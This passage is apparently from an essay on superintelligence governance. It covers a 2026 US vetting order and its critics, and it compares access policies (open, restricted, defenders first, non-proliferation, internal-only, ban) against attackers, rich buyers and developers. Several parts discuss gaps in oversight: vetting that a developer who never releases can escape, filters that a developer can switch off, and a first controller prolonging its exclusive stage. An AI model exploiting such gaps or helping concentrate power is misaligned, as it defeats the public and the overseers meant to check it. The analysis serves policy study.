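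This kind of secrecy can only delay others. If researchers at two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third group with a comparable model could probably do so too, and it now knows there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that there are laboratories outside the United States too. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

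Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first planned. They are rich and learned of the problem before almost anyone else, so a hospital or a small bank will probably take longer. Until everyone has switched, a few companies and one government will know about weaknesses that they cannot safely explain to the people at risk.

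The episode is also a small example of what an internal superintelligence could do. No customer used these models, and a filter on a public product would not have prevented the discovery. Safety depended on whether the researchers and their employers behaved well.

### Government vetting

The US government wants to see such models early. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that told federal agencies to design a voluntary vetting framework. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how it should work:

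1. The government measures a model's hacking abilities with a classified test.
2. If they are strong enough, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get the model early.

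The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be weeks before the public can buy the model. The order also says it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. The government would also collect sensitive details about the models in one place, which could attract spies and criminals.

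Mingyan Liu also criticises the order in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), because the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The order also gives no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether the government chose them fairly. Liu proposes that independent research centres check the assessments and that a standards agency publish the criteria.

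Supporters can reply that a voluntary scheme is quick to set up and that companies have good reasons to cooperate. The government had shown by mid-June that it could take Fable 5 off the market within hours, so a company that skipped the voluntary review would take a commercial risk. That makes the framework stronger in practice than its voluntary status suggests, though companies may find it hard to predict what officials will do.

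The framework has two further gaps that would matter with a superintelligence. It measures only hacking ability, so a model could be extremely dangerous in biology and still fall below the threshold. The 30 days are also counted from a planned release, so a developer that never intends to release its model has no date to count from, and the government might learn least about the systems that the fewest people can use.

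### Who should have access

People who would let everyone have the strongest AI, such as cousin_it, generally distrust whoever would otherwise control it. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, though they doubt that anyone will have a superintelligence to sell. The best argument for open access is that nobody has to find an honest company or government. Open access is hard to justify if even one cheap weapon can't be defended against, because a lone attacker would then have everything they need except the materials.

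*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, favours broad access with dangerous knowledge withheld. Hardly anyone needs to know how to make a pandemic virus, so most customers lose nothing if that knowledge is withheld. If the whole system were withheld, they would be vulnerable to those who had it. Companies already sell hosted models in roughly this way. The approach works as long as the dangerous knowledge is a small and recognisable part of the system's knowledge. It does less to stop a rich buyer from using legal advice, lobbying and persuasion to dominate a market or a country, because each of those is an ordinary service.

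Anthropic and OpenAI favour giving defenders access first, at least in computer security. OpenAI says in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced abilities should reach defenders broadly, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The argument is strongest where a repair is permanent, such as a fix to a software flaw, because it still protects people when others get the model later. Vaccines and better ventilation might give similar protection against biological threats, but they take much longer to reach everyone, so a head start of a few weeks would not be enough.

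Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI. They want governments to track advanced chips and developers to protect their models' parameters from theft, much as states guard the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Threats of retaliation can deter a government but may not deter a terrorist who is willing to die, so the safest course is to keep the weapon out of the terrorist's hands. Even rival states share an interest in doing so. Between states, the paper relies on deterrence, since a country that feared a rival's bid for dominance could sabotage the rival's AI project.

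The history of uranium and encryption suggests that access controls would work better for chips than for a model's parameters. The controls would also have to begin before anyone released a superintelligence for download, because nobody could recall the copies afterwards.

Others would keep a superintelligence inside the company that built it and sell only what the system produces. Axios reported in November that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this for future models. The best argument for it is that no customer could misuse the system directly. But everyone would have to trust the company to choose the right projects and not to seize power. A rich buyer might also be able to commission work that a poor one could not.

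In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligence with anything like present methods. They think nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its makers intend, so it would make little difference who held it. Herd and cousin_it would also rather have no superintelligence than one that obeys a particular person. A ban would mean losing every cure superintelligence would have found, and it would need to hold in every country that has enough chips.

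| Position | One lone attacker | One rich buyer | One developer that keeps the system to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all | Has the full system | Can run more copies than others | Faces rivals with similar systems |
| Dangerous knowledge withheld | Must defeat the safeguards | Can buy lawful influence in bulk | Faces capable customers, but has the only unrestricted version |
| Defenders first | Faces better defences, if defenders finish in time | Cannot qualify by paying | Can ignore the policy unless a law requires it |
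| Non-proliferation | Has no copy and a restricted service at most | Would have trouble gathering enough chips in secret | Other states may threaten it, but its own country may be unprotected |
| Internal use only | Would have to steal access | Buys products | Has nobody outside to stop it |
| Not building it | Has no system to use | Has nothing to buy | Would be breaking the ban, with no rival if it succeeded |

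The lone attacker is the easiest of the three to restrain with existing tools, because identity checks, filters and account closures all work on customers. These tools don't restrain a developer, which runs the filters and can switch them off for its own staff. Restraining a developer requires laws, inspectors or rivals, and wide access automatically provides only the rivals.

A country could also adopt several of these positions in turn. A developer might keep a superintelligence internal while people outside the company tested it, then give it to defenders, and sell a restricted version once the defenders had finished their repairs. This would give each group some of what it wants. But whoever controlled the system first would have reasons to extend the first stage, and could use the superintelligence to help argue that the world was not yet ready for the next stage.
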